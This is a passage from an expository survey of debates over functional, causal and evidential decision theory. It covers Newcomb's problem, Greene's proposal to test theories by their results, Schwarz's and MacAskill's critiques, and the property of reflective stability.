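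Yudkowsky and Soares call finding such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They answer that mathematicians reason well about conjectures that they have not yet proved or disproved. This is only a partial answer, because a mathematician who is unsure of a conjecture does not have to suppose something she knows is false. Demski adds that Yudkowsky and Soares left the theory vague partly on purpose, so that it could cover several theories. He thinks updateless decision theory avoids the difficulty when there is only one player and the rules of the game specify how policies lead to results.

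*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends the functional theory by arguing that one-boxing must be correct if the prediction and the choice depend on the same function. The inference may be right, but MacAskill and Schwarz question the assumption.

### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene offers a way to justify such theories without first settling what their suppositions mean. He wants decision theorists to test theories by their results in thought experiments, as pharmaceutical researchers test drugs by their results in patients. He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails and offered a prize if they matched a partner in another room. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, and picking at random wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and so win more often. Schelling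 concluded that the rational rule is the one that works best, whatever its justification.

In Newcomb's problem, the result of the test depends on what the experimenter varies. If she fixes the contents of the boxes and varies the act, two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. If she assigns people different decision theories and then lets the predictor study them, those whose theory recommends one-boxing become rich. Both experiments measure causes and effects, so Greene thinks someone can favor one-boxing without accepting the evidential account of expected utility.

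His analysis identifies the disagreement more precisely than Lewis's standoff did, but we can't determine by experiment whether to vary acts or theories. An experiment's results also depend on who hands out the prizes. In a 2022 post, Schwarz described a demon that gives the million to people it expects to take both boxes in the ordinary problem, so two-boxers end up rich.

Yudkowsky and Soares exclude cases like this by claiming success only in "fair" problems, where what happens to a person depends only on her behavior in the problem at hand. They admit they can't yet define fairness formally. Schwarz objects that by causal standards Newcomb's own problem is unfair, because the result depends partly on what is already in the box.

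He also gives a case with no hostile demon. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. The theory recommends having children, because if it recommended against it, his father would probably have had none and the man would not exist. A causal decision theorist in his place would stay childless and be happier. One reader replied that people who follow functional decision theory are more likely to exist in such families. But the man already exists, so this reply supports his choice only if we judge the procedure he shares with his father rather than his act.

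### Who found the arguments convincing

Carlsmith's essay contains one of the clearest first-person accounts. His main example is a prisoner's dilemma much like Lewis's, but between two identical, deterministic AI programs in identical rooms. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and causal decision theory recommends taking the $1,000. But if one sends the million, so does the other, and if one writes a word on its whiteboard, the same word appears on the other's. Carlsmith concludes from this and other cases that causal decision theory is wrong. He writes that taking the $1,000 "just seems to me pretty crazy", but he is less attached to the idea that one-boxing is the only rational choice in Newcomb's problem.

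A reader of the essay says that thinking about the two programs removed a doubt about Newcomb's problem. The reader had long been able to follow the arguments, but something about them "still felt wrong and stupid at some deep level". The example may work better than Newcomb's because nobody has to wonder how a predictor operates. However, it doesn't favor the functional theory over the evidential one, since both recommend sending the million.

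Christiano's change of mind was smaller. Christiano (2018) argued for evidential decision theory in *EDT vs CDT* on September 19. Eleven days later, in *EDT vs CDT 2*, he wrote that he had left out an important argument on the other side. Evidential decision theory can require a person to ask what would be likely given an act she is certain not to perform, but the usual formula for conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero. He had come to think that his case was incomplete, not necessarily that its conclusion was wrong. In the interview he said that most people would probably cooperate with an exact copy of themselves.

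Specialists were mostly unconvinced by the functional theory. Schwarz refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, neglected earlier work by Gauthier and by Justin Fisher, and claimed without good grounds that Joyce's representation theorem applied to the theory. He says he also disagreed with its conclusions, but that this was not why he criticized it as a referee. MacAskill wrote that many people in the online rationalist community took the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not. Greene reports that Arntzenius called people who take only the million from transparent boxes "insane".

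The argument continued online in June 2026, when *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* repeated the two main complaints, that the theory is too vague to give advice and that its supposed advice is absurd. Its author had debated the theory's supporters at length in person, apparently without either side conceding. In July, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* offered supporters a different justification for the same recommendations. Everyone agrees that it helps to commit in advance to refusing a blackmailer who can predict the answer. The post proposes extending this to a general commitment that covers situations a person has not yet thought of. This approach removes the need for a theory of impossible suppositions, but a person following it needs a reason to keep a commitment she never actually made.

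### A procedure that would choose itself

A decision procedure is reflectively stable if someone using it to choose which procedure to follow from now on would choose the same one. According to Meacham, Skyrms discussed this property in 1982 and called such rules self-recommending. Causal decision theory is not reflectively stable when someone expects to meet a new predictor, and evidential decision theory is not when someone expects to meet transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against both theories, because they expect that someone following the correct theory would choose to keep following it. They report that in a 2015 conversation Joyce accepted that a rational person may want to change procedures, but did not regard this as a reason to give up causal decision theory.

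Stability is not enough to make a procedure rational. Yudkowsky and Soares mention, for another purpose, a rule of picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. When used to choose among the alphabetical, causal, evidential and functional rules, it picks the alphabetical one. The procedure that the causal theorist adopted on Tuesday is a more serious example. It gives her no reason to replace it, yet by following it she still takes both boxes from Monday's predictor, which one-boxers consider a mistake.

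Stability may not be necessary either. Suppose a woman knows that a coin landed heads but expects to forget this before she can bet on it. She would do better with a rule of always betting on heads than with any sensible rule for weighing evidence, but this doesn't mean the sensible rules are flawed. Meacham gives similar examples of people who expect their values to change or their willpower to fail. He therefore applies the test only to people who expect to learn from evidence properly, keep the same values and stick to their rule.

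Someone could offer a large prize to anyone who abandons a particular decision procedure by tonight. A person who follows that procedure and wants the prize should then abandon it, and the same offer could target any procedure that aims at good results. To exclude such offers as unfair, Yudkowsky and Soares would need a definition of fairness, which they lack. MacAskill points out a more ordinary reason to choose a different procedure. Nobody could do the calculations these theories require at every moment, so under each theory we should rely mostly on rules of thumb. A theory can therefore be right about what makes a choice rational even if it implies that people shouldn't use it for most of their decisions.
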